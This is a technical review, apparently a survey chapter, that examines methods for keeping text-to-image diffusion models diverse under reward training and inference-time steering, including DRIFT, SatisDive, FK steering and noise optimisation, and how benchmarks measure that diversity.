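*Beyond the Dirac Delta* combines three changes to GRPO in a method called DRIFT. First, DRIFT generates twice as many images as it needs for each prompt and trains on the half that lie closest together, which tends to remove images with unusually high or low rewards. Second, it adds fading noise to the prompt's embedding during training, much as CADS does when generating images. Third, it gives each image a bonus equal to its average squared DreamSim distance from the rest of its group.

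The researchers ran the competing methods themselves. The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore. The last two columns, calculated from the published values, give the share of plain GRPO's diversity loss that each method avoided.

| Method | Reward | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity | Loss avoided, DreamSim | Loss avoided, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
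| Base model | 0.17 | 0.647 | 0.213 | | |
| GRPO | 0.74 | 0.376 | 0.097 | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.401 | 0.109 | 9% | 10% |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.86 | 0.440 | 0.114 | 23% | 14% |
| GARDO | 0.85 | 0.444 | 0.118 | 25% | 18% |
| DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.469 | 0.124 | 34% | 23% |

DRIFT does best on both measures, but three quarters of the loss in CLIP diversity remains. The gap between the measures is wider on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where DRIFT avoided 52 per cent of the loss in DreamSim diversity but only 20 per cent in CLIP diversity. Since DRIFT's bonus is computed with DreamSim, the model has probably learned, in part, to vary the features DreamSim measures.

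*Beyond the Dirac Delta* claims that its method, DRIFT, achieves 3.9 to 81.4 per cent more diversity than its competitors at matched reward. The 81.4 per cent figure is for recall, on which DRIFT scored 0.17, the competitors 0.07 to 0.14, and the base model 1. On DreamSim diversity in the same setting, DRIFT scored 6 per cent higher than GARDO and 7 per cent higher than DiverseGRPO.

It is less clear how the researchers matched the rewards. They calculated their percentages by averaging the ratios between the published diversity values, but the rewards listed beside those values differ. Either the diversity and reward values come from different stages of training, or the rewards were not equal. DRIFT leads on average in both cases, because its listed reward is also the highest. It does not lead in every comparison, though. For example, DiverseGRPO had a higher Vendi score on Stable Diffusion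 1.5 trained on HPSv2 (48.7 against 45.9).

### Does DRIFT's bonus leave the best model unchanged?

Adding a bonus to a reward normally changes which behaviour is best. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* claims that DRIFT's bonus does not, and gives a proof based on potential-based reward shaping, a technique that Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. The technique gives every state a number d, called its potential, and at each step adds a bonus equal to the change in d. In DRIFT, a state is a partly denoised picture and d is its diversity.

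Ignoring the discount factor, which makes no difference here, the bonuses along a path from the starting noise to the finished image add up to

d(finished image) − d(starting noise)

The intermediate terms cancel. The standard guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end. The total is then −d(starting noise), which the model cannot influence, so the best behaviour stays the same.

DRIFT sets the potential to zero at the other end, the starting noise, which the paper assumes has no diversity. The total bonus is then d(finished image). The model can influence that value, so the bonus is an ordinary diversity reward. Suppose image A has a reward of 1.0 and a diversity of 0.1, while image B has a reward of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.4. A scores higher without the bonus, but adding half of the diversity to the reward puts B ahead, 1.10 to 1.05.

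The proof goes wrong at the last step. It subtracts the potential from the value of every state and shows that the resulting values satisfy the equation for the best policy with the bonus. But a finished image has no future reward, so its value must be zero. After the subtraction, its value is −d times the weight of the bonus, which is zero only if the image's diversity, d, is zero. So the claim that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged fails.

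Two further details would undermine the claim even with the right potential. DRIFT caps the bonus and normalises it separately from the main reward, so the bonuses no longer add up to a change in potential. An image's diversity also depends on the other images in its group, whereas the proof treats it as a property of a single state. The paper's own test gives another reason to doubt the claim, because a heavy weight on the bonus kept the main reward from converging, even though the theorem allows any weight.

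DRIFT can work because the theorem that its bonus leaves the optimum unchanged is false. If the theorem were true, a model trained on PickScore without a KL penalty would still do best by repeating its highest-scoring image, and the bonus could at most delay the collapse. The bonus moves the optimum because it acts as an ordinary reward. Suppose two pictures of the same breed have distance 0 and a greyhound and a terrier have distance 1. If greyhounds score 0.1 higher and the bonus has a weight of 0.5, training settles at 60 per cent greyhounds, where both breeds get the same total of score and weighted bonus. The average score is then slightly lower than if every picture showed a greyhound.

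### How much of the loss comes from the optimiser?

DRIFT's other two components do not change the reward. If they preserve diversity at the same reward score, part of the usual loss of diversity comes from how training searches for high-scoring images. Adding noise to prompts during training raised diversity by 3 to 15 per cent at matched reward, while adding the same noise only at generation time made no noticeable difference.

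Selecting similar images gave 9 to 31 per cent more diversity than selecting images with widely spread rewards. The experiment doesn't show how either method compares with using every image. The paper's explanation, that large differences in reward sharpen the distribution, is incomplete because GRPO already divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which removes the overall size of those differences.

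Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, made the optimiser less noisy. DDPO, the earlier reinforcement-learning method, estimates its update from one image per prompt and compares its reward with a running average from previous updates. Their method, LOOP, generates K images and compares each reward with the average of the others:

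A = reward − average reward of the other K − 1 images

Unlike GRPO, LOOP doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. For rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best image has an advantage of 0.4. For rewards of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, its advantage is 0.04. GRPO would give the best image an advantage of 1.34 in both cases. LOOP's updates are therefore smaller once the images are almost equally good. If all K rewards are the same, the advantages are zero and the shares of retrievers and greyhounds don't change. With a baseline that lags behind, an update can reinforce whichever breed happened to be sampled, and chance alone can make the other rare.

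On Stable Diffusion 2, LOOP with K = 4 scored 0.79 for giving objects the right colours, compared with 0.68 for DDPO, and 0.67 for shapes, compared with 0.57. With K = 2, it did about as well as DDPO. Gupta and colleagues compare the methods at an equal number of prompts, so LOOP with K = 4 generated four times as many images as DDPO, and some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

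It is not clear whether LOOP also preserves diversity. Gupta and colleagues left out the KL penalty, citing earlier findings that it made no difference to final performance. They examined the effect on diversity through example images, and all their numerical results are rewards. LOOP could plausibly increase diversity, since it removes two ways training can favour one good image over another, but confirming this would require comparing diversity scores at matched reward.

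## Can every image in a batch meet a standard and still differ from the rest?

Someone choosing a picture for a poster wants several good options that look different. A developer can try to provide them without changing the model's weights by generating extra images to choose from, steering images while they form, or adjusting the noise they start from. A reward floor defines "good" as a minimum score that every returned image must reach. No steering method has yet met such a floor for every image, and on FLUX.1-dev the newest one would probably do worse than generating seven images and keeping the best four.

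### Discarding the images that fail

Suppose half of a model's images meet the standard and the user wants four that do. If the developer generates images in sets of four and keeps a set only when all four pass, one set in 16 will pass on average, so the developer must generate an average of 64 images. If the developer instead checks each image separately and keeps those that pass, the average is eight. For a pass rate p, the averages are 4/p⁴ and 4/p.

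| Pass rate | Images needed, rejecting whole sets | Images needed, rejecting one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64 | 8 |
| 10% | 40,000 | 40 |
| 1% | 400 million | 400 |

A developer can replace each failing image individually or reject the whole set if any image fails. Both methods are forms of rejection sampling, and both sample from the base model's distribution restricted to passing images, which keep their original proportions. In *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026) dismiss rejection because it may take too much computation, since the chance that a whole set passes falls exponentially with its size. That objection applies only to rejecting whole sets. They also require each set to be varied, which a developer can check only on a complete set, but the developer can fill the set with passing images first. If half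 of all images pass and one in three of the filled sets is varied enough, an acceptable set of four takes 24 generated images on average.

The number of images the program must generate depends heavily on the prompt. If images pass 95 per cent of the time for half of the prompts and 5 per cent of the time for the other half, the average pass rate is 50 per cent, but getting four passing images takes about four attempts for an easy prompt and 80 for a hard one. If the model never produced a passing image for a prompt, the program would run forever.

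Rejection sampling can also produce the tilted distribution, which reweights images by exp(reward/β). The program accepts each image with probability exp((reward − highest possible reward)/β). *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a version that accepts or rejects single denoising steps, so the program can discard an image before finishing it.

### Copying promising images before they are finished

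*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes Feynman–Kac (FK) steering, which also compares images while they form. The sampler denoises several candidates together. At chosen steps, it estimates each candidate's finished image, scores the estimate, and draws a new set of candidates from the old one, favouring high scores. A high-scoring candidate may appear in the new set several times, and a low-scoring one may drop out.

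The method aims for the tilted distribution, with weights exp(λ · reward), where λ is 1/β. Each resampling step uses a factor called a potential. As *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) explains in adapting the method to flow models, the potentials along a candidate's path must multiply to the weight of its finished image. One choice that works is

exp(λ · (current score − previous score))

with the first "previous score" set to zero. When the potentials multiply, the intermediate scores cancel. Flow models need a stochastic sampler here, because two copies of a candidate would stay identical under a deterministic one.

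Suppose four half-formed pictures score 9, 9.5, 10 and 11 at the first resampling step. With λ = 1.5, the setting that Zhai and colleagues used on FLUX.1-dev, the best picture has a 73 per cent chance of filling each place in the new set. If the program fills the places independently, the best picture has a 28 per cent chance of filling all four. With λ = 5, that chance rises to 97 per cent.

Zhai and colleagues prove that if a single candidate has the highest score, the chance of getting four copies of it approaches certainty as λ grows. Relative to the best candidate, a rival's weight is a constant times exp(−λ · gap between their scores), which shrinks to zero. The expected number of places that go to rivals therefore shrinks to zero too, and the chance that any rival survives is at most that number. Fresh noise in the remaining steps makes the copies differ a little, and they differ less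 the later the copying happens.

Random resampling loses candidates even when all scores are equal. Four independent draws from four equally weighted candidates keep about 2.7 of them on average. Systematic resampling, which *VASR* (2026) uses, spaces the draws evenly, so each of the four survives exactly once. But the paper also offers a variant that deliberately favours high-scoring candidates. In tests by Zhai and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version that gave duplicate places to the best candidate had an average DreamSim distance of 0.36 between images, compared with 0.54 without that rule.

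DAS, a method from 2025, resamples candidates and, at every step, moves each one in the direction that raises its reward. Like DRaFT, it needs a reward with a usable gradient, and following that gradient gives the sampler more opportunity to exploit the reward model's flaws.

### Making images repel one another

Other methods ignore the reward and push the images in a batch apart. *Particle Guidance* (2023) defines a joint potential Φ, a function of the whole batch that can be larger when the images differ. The sampler then replaces each image's score with

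score(zᵢ) + ∇ᵢ log Φ(z₁, …, zₙ)

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to image i. The paper reports a better trade-off between diversity and quality for both pictures and the shapes of molecules. A later test found almost no effect. In *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, five images per prompt from Stable Diffusion 3 had an average Vendi score of 4.25 both with and without particle guidance.

*Negative Token Merging* (2024), or NegToMe, works inside the network, pushing an image's features away from the matching features of another image. This is the opposite of ordinary token merging, which combines similar tokens to save computation.

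Repulsion can make images differ by damaging them as well as by changing their composition. Vinograd, Achituve and Fetaya (2026), in *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance*, argue that it drives images away from the data distribution and causes visible artifacts. Their method, EDDY, uses interactions that leave each image's own distribution unchanged as long as the images are independent. These interactions can't create diversity alone, so EDDY starts from negatively correlated noises. In the simplest case, a noise ε is paired with its mirror image −ε, which is also an ordinary Gaussian sample but is as different from ε as possible. Vinograd and colleagues report better image quality and prompt consistency than earlier particle methods at matched diversity on FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-klein and SDXL.

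OSCAR, which Wu, Wan and colleagues (2026) present in *Letting Trajectories Spread*, pushes images apart only at right angles to the model's own velocity v:

push ← push − (push · v / |v|²) · v

The aim is to spread the images sideways without slowing their progress towards a clean picture. OSCAR applies the same projection to its added noise, but this has very little effect in high dimensions, because random noise is already almost at right angles to any given direction. The projection removes half of the noise's energy on average in the paper's two-dimensional toy example, but only about one part in 786,432 in a list of 786,432 numbers. So if the added noise does no harm to real images, the projection is not the reason.

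The images can also receive slightly different prompts. In *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions*, Dehayem Kenfouo, Zweig and colleagues (2026) find the changes to the prompt's embedding that most affect the predicted picture, and assign a different one to each image. On SDXL, this raised the Vendi score for five images from 4.50 to 4.73 and lowered the CLIP score from 32.0 to 31.4. CADS had a Vendi score of 4.63 and a CLIP score of 31.8, so it is unclear which method has the better trade-off.

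### Optimising the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the image, so a developer can influence the result before sampling begins. They can find reliable seeds by trial and error or optimise the noise directly.

Kim, Um and Ye (2025), in *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization*, begin with a batch of random noises. The network makes a rough one-step prediction of the clean picture from each, and the program stores these predictions as anchors. It then adjusts the noises to reduce the average of

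−log[exp(s(i, anchor i)/(γτ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ)]

where s is the similarity between two predictions, after averaging away their fine detail, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to similarity. The top of the fraction pulls each prediction towards its anchor, and the bottom pushes it away from the others. Larger batches add more repulsion, so Kim and colleagues derive a value of γ to balance it, about 0.88 for five images at τ = 0.1. Ordinary sampling then starts from the adjusted noises.

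*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* replaces the sum over pairs with the determinant of the similarity matrix, which measures the volume the whole batch spans. Three copies of one picture plus an unrelated picture have the same average distance as four pictures with pairwise similarities of 0.5, but the determinant is 0 for the first set and 0.31 for the second. Maximising the determinant therefore penalises copies much more than the pairwise sum does.

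On Stable Diffusion 3, the Vendi score was 4.25 for ordinary sampling, 4.32 for the contrastive method and 4.40 for the determinant method. ImageReward fell slightly, from 1.05 for ordinary sampling to 1.04 for the contrastive method and 1.01 for the determinant method. The determinant contributed little at this batch size. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing it with a plain sum over pairs, with everything else the same, changed the Vendi score from 4.802 to 4.801. Keeping the predictions near their starting points mattered much more for quality. Without that restriction, ImageReward on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.11 to −0.05, and some Stable Diffusion 3 images had corrupted colours or looked like cartoons.

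*It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) applies noise optimisation to distilled generators, which often return nearly the same picture for every seed. Because these generators need few steps, the program can generate the finished images, measure their quality and diversity, and follow the gradient back through the whole sampler to the noise. A further term in the objective keeps the length of each noise vector close to that of ordinary Gaussian noise. The program stops when the batch reaches a target diversity or the computing budget runs out.

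They generated four images per prompt for the GenEval prompts:

| Generator | DreamSim, ordinary noise | DreamSim, optimised | HPSv2, ordinary noise | HPSv2, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.262 | 0.457 | 0.284 | 0.292 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.307 | 0.446 | 0.304 | 0.293 |

The optimiser was set up to raise HPSv2, so that score is not an independent check on quality. The Vendi score reached its maximum of 4 on every SDXL-Turbo prompt, but it used the same image-recognition network as the diversity objective, so the gain in DreamSim is better evidence of diversity.

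Some of the gain on FLUX.1-schnell doesn't require optimisation. Harrington and colleagues also tried "pink" noise, which has slightly stronger broad patterns and weaker fine grain than ordinary noise. On its own, it raised DreamSim from 0.307 to 0.362 and lowered HPSv2 from 0.304 to 0.297.

On FLUX.1-schnell, the optimiser also returns an image to its last acceptable version if its quality drops below a threshold. This keeps images that start above the threshold from ending up below it, but does not help images that start below it.

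### How SatisDive works

A developer could steer for reward and diversity together by maximising a weighted total,

λ · (sum of rewards) + μ · diversity

Zhai and colleagues point out that when reward and diversity are added together with weights λ and μ, one extra unit of diversity makes up for a loss of μ/λ in reward, so a bad but unusual image can still be worth including. They instead require every image to reach a reward floor ρ and the average distance between images to reach a cutoff δ. Reward above the floor earns no further credit. They call this "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for accepting whatever is good enough.

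Their method, SatisDive, replaces the two requirements with smooth penalties. On FLUX.1-dev, it carries four candidates through 28 denoising steps and intervenes at every fourth step up to the 24th:

1. It predicts each candidate's finished image and scores the prediction.
2. It sets a cutoff τ, equal to the highest score minus a tolerance Δ.
3. It gives each candidate a weight q = 1/(1 + exp((τ − score)/β_r)), which is near 1 well above the cutoff and near 0 well below it. The scale β_r is the standard deviation of the batch's scores.
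4. It adjusts the candidates to reduce

   −Σ log qₖ + log(1 + exp((δ − D)/β_d))

   where β_d sets how sharply the second penalty responds, and D is the average distance between candidates, with each pair weighted by qᵢqⱼ.
5. In the second half of sampling, it looks for candidates that are below the cutoff and not improving fast enough to reach it. It replaces each of them with a copy of a randomly chosen candidate above the cutoff.

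Suppose the scores are 7, 9, 10 and 10.5, with Δ = 1.5 and, for simplicity, β_r = 1. The cutoff is 9, and the weights are 0.12, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.82. The distance between the candidates that scored 10 and 10.5 counts about seven times as much as the distance between those that scored 7 and 10, so a poor image gains little credit for being unusual.

The cutoff depends on the best image in the batch. Zhai and colleagues use the floor ρ only to evaluate the results, not during sampling. On FLUX.1-dev their floor was 9.66, so four images scoring 8.0, 8.5, 9.0 and 9.4 would all clear a cutoff of 7.9 but fall below the floor. SatisDive can bring the weakest images closer in score to the best one, but it cannot ensure that the best one meets the floor.

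As β_r and β_d shrink to zero, the penalties provably become equivalent to the two strict requirements, with the floor set equal to the current cutoff. The actual sampler keeps both above zero, takes a limited number of steps and rescales the two gradients separately, so the proof does not guarantee that its output meets those requirements.

### The results on FLUX.1-dev

Zhai and colleagues generated four images for each of 499 prompts and scored them with HPSv3. They set the floor at the base model's median score over all prompts, so half of its images pass by definition. SatisDive used Δ = 1.5.

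| Method | Images that reach the floor | Worst score in the batch | Mean score | DreamSim distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.0% | 8.60 | 9.65 | 0.663 |
| NegToMe | 27.6% | 6.30 | 8.17 | 0.885 |
| FK steering | 57.0% | 9.54 | 10.07 | 0.306 |
| FK steering with NegToMe | 33.3% | 7.69 | 8.70 | 0.360 |
| VASR | 59.8% | 9.99 | 10.17 | 0.053 |
| DAS | 61.2% | 10.06 | 10.26 | 0.059 |
| SatisDive | 55.2% | 9.39 | 10.03 | 0.555 |

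No method comes close to meeting the floor for every image. DAS does best, but nearly 39 per cent of its images fail. Its four images for each prompt are almost identical, so they probably pass or fail together for most prompts. SatisDive keeps most of the base model's variety, but at most 55.2 per cent of its batches can have contained only passing images. The 95 per cent intervals for the pass rates extend about four percentage points either way, so the differences among the steering methods are uncertain. The differences in diversity are far larger than their margins of error.

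FK steering and NegToMe used together had a lower pass rate than the base model and much less variety.

Zhai and colleagues also varied Δ for SatisDive and λ for FK steering to trace each method's trade-off curve. At DreamSim distances covered by both curves, SatisDive had the higher worst score, by up to 0.43. On SANA-1.6B, another flow model, with ImageReward as the reward, its advantage was up to 0.70. In that test, SatisDive with Δ = 0.3 had a 73.5 per cent pass rate and a DreamSim distance of 0.591, compared with 65.1 per cent and 0.046 for VASR.

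A high pass rate can also come from exploiting the reward. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 84 per cent of DAS's images met the minimum ImageReward score, but their average score on HPSv3, which DAS had not used, was −4.01, compared with 5.77 for the base model. SatisDive avoided this failure, with HPSv3 scores of 6.24 to 6.57.

### Where SatisDive's improvement comes from

On FLUX.1-dev, the late copying accounts for almost all of the gain in reward. When Zhai and colleagues switched it off, the worst score fell from 9.39 to 8.58 and the pass rate fell to 50 per cent, both nearly the same as the base model's. Removing the diversity penalty lowered the DreamSim distance only from 0.56 to 0.54. The gradient adjustments mattered more on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the pass rate without copying was still 64 per cent.

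The copying also produces some near-duplicates that the average distance doesn't reveal. On FLUX.1-dev, SatisDive replaced at least one candidate for 314 of the 499 prompts. All the replacements came at the last two interventions, when little denoising remained. The finished copies had an average DreamSim distance of 0.195 from their sources, compared with an average of 0.555 for the whole experiment. A user who asks for four images will often get three distinct ones and a variation on one of them.

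### Is steering better than generating more images?

SGI, a selection method by Parmar and colleagues, starts with 128 candidates, discards most of them during denoising and returns four. It chooses the set with the highest total of reward and weighted diversity. A pass, the unit of computation in the comparison below, is one run of the generator's network on one candidate.

| Method on FLUX.1-dev | Network passes | Images that reach the floor | Worst score | DreamSim distance |
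|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 112 | 50.0% | 8.60 | 0.663 |
| SatisDive | at most 200 | 55.2% | 9.39 | 0.555 |
| SGI, diversity weight 0 | 340 | 59.2% | 9.32 | 0.647 |
| SGI, diversity weight 6 | 340 | 56.3% | 8.89 | 0.744 |

With no weight on diversity, SGI had a higher pass rate than SatisDive, more varied images and nearly the same worst score. But it needed at least 1.7 times as many passes and many more evaluations of the reward model.

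A simpler method would be to generate seven complete images and return the best four. This would take 196 passes, close to SatisDive's maximum. The worst of the four would be the median of the seven. If scores for a prompt are spread symmetrically around their mean, this median would average 9.65, the base model's mean score, compared with 9.39 for SatisDive. On HPDv2, a larger set of 3,200 prompts, the same estimate gives 13.36, compared with 13.07 for SatisDive. The images should also stay nearly as varied as the base model's, as SGI's did when it selected for reward alone.

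Zhai and colleagues do not include this method as a baseline, so the figures for it are predictions. Steering also looks better on SANA, where the same reasoning predicts a worst score of about 0.9 to 1.0, while SatisDive reached 1.29.

In a timing test with three prompts, SatisDive took 60.8 seconds for four images, compared with 22.5 for the base model, 37.7 for FK steering and 117.2 for DAS. At the base model's speed, seven images would take about 39 seconds, plus the time to score them.

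### Capping the reward does not restore variety

If reward above the floor has no value, a developer could cap the reward at the floor. Every passing image would then tie for the highest reward, and the collapse lemma would no longer imply that the images must be alike.

Zhai and colleagues tested this on SANA by capping each score in DAS at the floor. The DreamSim distance rose from 0.016 to 0.066, still far below the 0.658 that SatisDive reached with Δ = 0.75. The pass rate went from 59.9 to 57.7 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change.

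Equal rewards for candidates that meet the floor allow variety but don't produce it. Resampling still replaces candidates below the floor with copies of better ones, and equal rewards do nothing to separate those copies afterward. When every candidate for a prompt is below the floor, the cap has no effect. The collapse in DAS therefore comes largely from how it searches, and a better reward alone would not prevent it.

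### Does a higher floor always cost diversity?

Zhai and colleagues also present a theorem about the trade-off between guaranteed score and diversity. Let p_ρ be the base distribution restricted to images that score at least ρ. They claim that raising ρ never increases diversity, and that p_ρ is the most diverse distribution that guarantees a score of at least ρ, among those with a finite KL divergence from the base model. The distributions p_ρ would then form the Pareto frontier of this trade-off.

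The proof assumes that removing possible images never raises diversity, and lowers it whenever the removed images had nonzero probability. This is restrictive, as the appendix shows. Diversity there depends only on which images are possible, not on how probable each one is. A model that draws retrievers 99.9 per cent of the time and greyhounds 0.1 per cent would be as diverse as one that draws them equally often. Neither DreamSim distance, which the experiments use, nor the Vendi score behaves this way.

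For such measures the theorem can fail. Suppose 90 per cent of a model's images are of one kind that fails the floor, and two kinds that pass make up 5 per cent each. The chance that two random images differ in kind is

1 − (0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.185

Once the failures are gone, each of the two passing kinds makes up half of the images, and the chance rises to 0.5. If the similarity between kinds is 0, the Vendi score rises from about 1.5 to 2. The higher minimum standard has improved both reward and diversity.

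The result depends on how common the failures are and how much they resemble one another. If the failing kind made up only 30 per cent of images and the two passing kinds 35 per cent each, the same change would lower the chance from 0.665 to 0.5.

The second claim is also false. Suppose every image meets the standard, and 90 per cent show retrievers and 10 per cent show greyhounds. An even split between the breeds guarantees the same minimum score and has a finite KL divergence from the base model, but it raises the chance that two images show different breeds from 0.18 to 0.5. The part of the theorem that still holds is that a higher minimum score cannot add kinds of image that a lower one excluded.

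With a diversity weight of 6, SGI raised the worst score from the base model's 8.60 to 8.89 and the DreamSim distance from 0.663 to 0.744. The base model's ordinary output was therefore not on the frontier between these two measures, and about three times the computation was enough to improve both.

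## Have newer models become less diverse?

A method that protects or restores diversity can only work with the variety its base model has, and several studies suggest that newer base models have less of it. The evidence is strongest for the open Stable Diffusion models of 2022 and 2023. Later comparisons are harder to interpret, partly because changing the guidance scale can affect diversity as much as changing the model. Distilled versions, which run faster, lose variety, but developers can restore much of it by correcting a single denoising step.

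### From Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL Turbo

In *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL that needs one to four steps. They ran each model at many settings, so that a high default guidance scale would not make a model look less diverse than it is. They varied the scale from 1.01 to 12.5, except on SDXL Turbo, which doesn't use guidance. They also tried keeping only the 10, 20 or 50 per cent of images that best matched the prompt according to CLIPScore.

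The study generated ten images for each of 5,000 COCO captions. It measured prompt consistency by having a VQA model answer questions about each image, and diversity by the average DreamSim distance between images from the same caption. It then drew a single Pareto frontier for all the models.

This frontier ran from older models to newer ones. Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave the most varied images, the two oldest models dominated the middle, and SDXL had the highest consistency and the least variety. SDXL Turbo did not reach the frontier. At moderate consistency, an older model would therefore give more variety than SDXL at any guidance scale, so the guidance setting can't explain the whole decline. The models can't be compared at the highest consistency, because neither older model could match SDXL there.

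Some of the older models' variety was of little use. Astolfi and colleagues note that the most diverse settings tended to produce noisy images, some of which had little to do with the prompt. The middle of the frontier is therefore better evidence of a decline than its most diverse end.

The researchers also measured realism, but the result depended on the measure. SDXL was far from the frontier for realism and diversity when they used precision and recall, which rely on the Inception network, but it was on the frontier when they used DreamSim. The researchers suggest that SDXL's images are smooth and lack the fine detail that Inception is sensitive to. SDXL Turbo had the highest precision, slightly above Stable Diffusion 2.1's, but much lower recall.

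A further test used 162 prompts, each naming an object and a world region, such as a car in Africa. Stable Diffusion 1.5 appeared on the frontier for all six regions. SDXL brought consistency and diversity for Africa closer to the levels for Europe and the Americas, but SDXL Turbo lost much of that improvement.

### What a model draws by default and on request

A model that usually draws brown dogs may still draw a black one when asked. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measures diversity and control separately. Its "Does-it" score shows how evenly a model varies an attribute that the prompt leaves open, and its "Can-it" score shows how well the model produces the attribute on request.

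The benchmark's prompts are based on COCO captions for 30 kinds of object, excluding people. A language model removed any attributes from the captions to give 930 general prompts, such as "The dog plays in the grass", then added one attribute at a time to give 14,641 specific prompts, such as "The brown dog plays in the grass". The benchmark has 494 attributes, grouped into types such as colour and material.

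For every image, a VQA model estimates the probability that it shows "a brown dog", "a black dog" and so on. Each attribute a then gets the score

S(a) = average probability of a − average probability of the other attributes of its type

The Does-it score is 1 minus the average absolute value of S(a) over the general prompts. It equals 1 when all attributes are equally common. The Can-it score is the average of S(a) over the prompts that request attribute a.

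Suppose there are three possible colours, the VQA model makes no mistakes, and every dog is brown. Then S is 1 for brown and −0.5 for each of the other two colours, which gives a Does-it score of 0.33. With k attributes, a total collapse, where every image shows the same attribute, scores 1 − 2/k. The benchmark has about 3.4 attributes per type, so a total collapse on every type would still score about 0.41.

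Teotia and colleagues tested four models with a guidance scale of 7.5. Flow-Int is an unreleased model.

| Model | Parameters | Does-it | Can-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

The paper concludes that larger models have become better at producing attributes on request and less diverse by default. The Does-it score falls with each increase in size, but the Can-it score peaks at Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The models also differ in age, architecture and training data, so size may not be the cause. The highest and lowest Does-it scores differ by only 0.030, about 5 per cent of the distance between total collapse and perfect balance.

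The scores for single attributes are easier to interpret. Given general prompts, all four models mostly drew passenger aeroplanes, wooden tables and perched birds. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large could also draw military aeroplanes, glass tables and flying birds when the prompt asked for them. But all four models tended to put blankets and pillows on beds even when the prompt asked for none. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't specify the wings' position, but struggled to do so on request.

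Guidance had a larger effect than the choice of model. As Flow-Int's guidance scale rose from 2 to 7.5, its Does-it score fell from 0.839 to 0.802 and its Can-it score rose from 0.261 to 0.315. The fall in Does-it is larger than the gap between the most and least diverse models in the table. Using the same scale for every model doesn't make the comparison fair, because the same setting can affect models differently. Bhat and colleagues give 3.5 as the default for FLUX.1-dev, so Teotia and colleagues ran it at more than twice its usual setting, which may have contributed to its last place.

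### Clearer images can score as less diverse

Another weakness of the Does-it score is that it depends on how clearly the images show their attributes. Suppose a model draws 70 per cent brown dogs and 30 per cent black ones, and these are the only two colours. If the VQA model gives the right colour a probability of 1 in every image, S is 0.4 for brown and −0.4 for black, and the Does-it score is 0.60. If the images are less clear, and the VQA model gives the right colour a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.2, S becomes 0.24 and −0.24, and the score rises to 0.76, although the mix of colours is the same.

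Clearer images raise the Can-it score. A model that always draws the requested colour scores 1 if its images are clear and 0.6 if they are murky. Greater clarity alone would therefore lower Does-it and raise Can-it, which is the pattern Teotia and colleagues report.

The table gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has a Can-it score 1.25 times that of Stable Diffusion 2.1. If clearer images were the only reason, every S would grow by the same factor and Does-it would fall from 0.815 to about 0.77. The measured value is 0.799, so clarity could explain the whole decline. For FLUX.1-dev, the same calculation gives 0.80 against a measured 0.785, so clarity could explain only part of the decline. Larger models probably also follow requests better, and if so, clarity explains less of both declines than these estimates suggest. Teotia and colleagues got consistent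 results with other VQA models, but those models would also give more confident answers for clearer images.

### How closely default variety follows the training data

To find where the models' defaults come from, Teotia and colleagues used a version of Flow-Int trained only on CC12M, a public collection of captioned pictures. They picked out the training pictures that showed the benchmark's objects and calculated S for each attribute, as they had for the generated images. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85. For example, ceramic bowls were common and wooden bowls were rare in both the training pictures and the generated images.

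A high correlation shows that the generator favours the same attributes as its training data, but not that its images are equally varied. If the generator doubled every imbalance in the data, the correlation would be the same. The same VQA model scored both sets, so any bias it has towards an attribute would also raise the correlation. There were exceptions, such as flying birds, which were fairly common in the training pictures but which the generator rarely drew from general prompts. Teotia and colleagues infer that adding more pictures of a neglected attribute may not always be enough.

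This experiment used one model and one collection, so it can't show whether changes in training data made newer generators less diverse. Astolfi and colleagues did not test that either, because most developers don't disclose how they filter their data. Both groups think optimising for human preference has reduced diversity. The collapse seen under reward training makes this plausible, but neither group tested this explanation on the models they compared.

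### Why distilled models repeat themselves

A base model may need 28 to 50 steps to make an image. In distillation, developers train a copy, the student, to produce similar images in one to four steps. A common method, distribution matching distillation (DMD), aims to minimise D(student ‖ base), the direction of the KL divergence that stays finite when a whole mode disappears, as in the example of the missing terriers. In practice, the program generates images with the student, adds noise to them, and compares the base model's score with an estimate of the student's own score on them. This comparison corrects the student when it generates an image that is unlikely under the base model. If the student never generates a greyhound, the comparison includes no greyhound images and so can't correct the omission.

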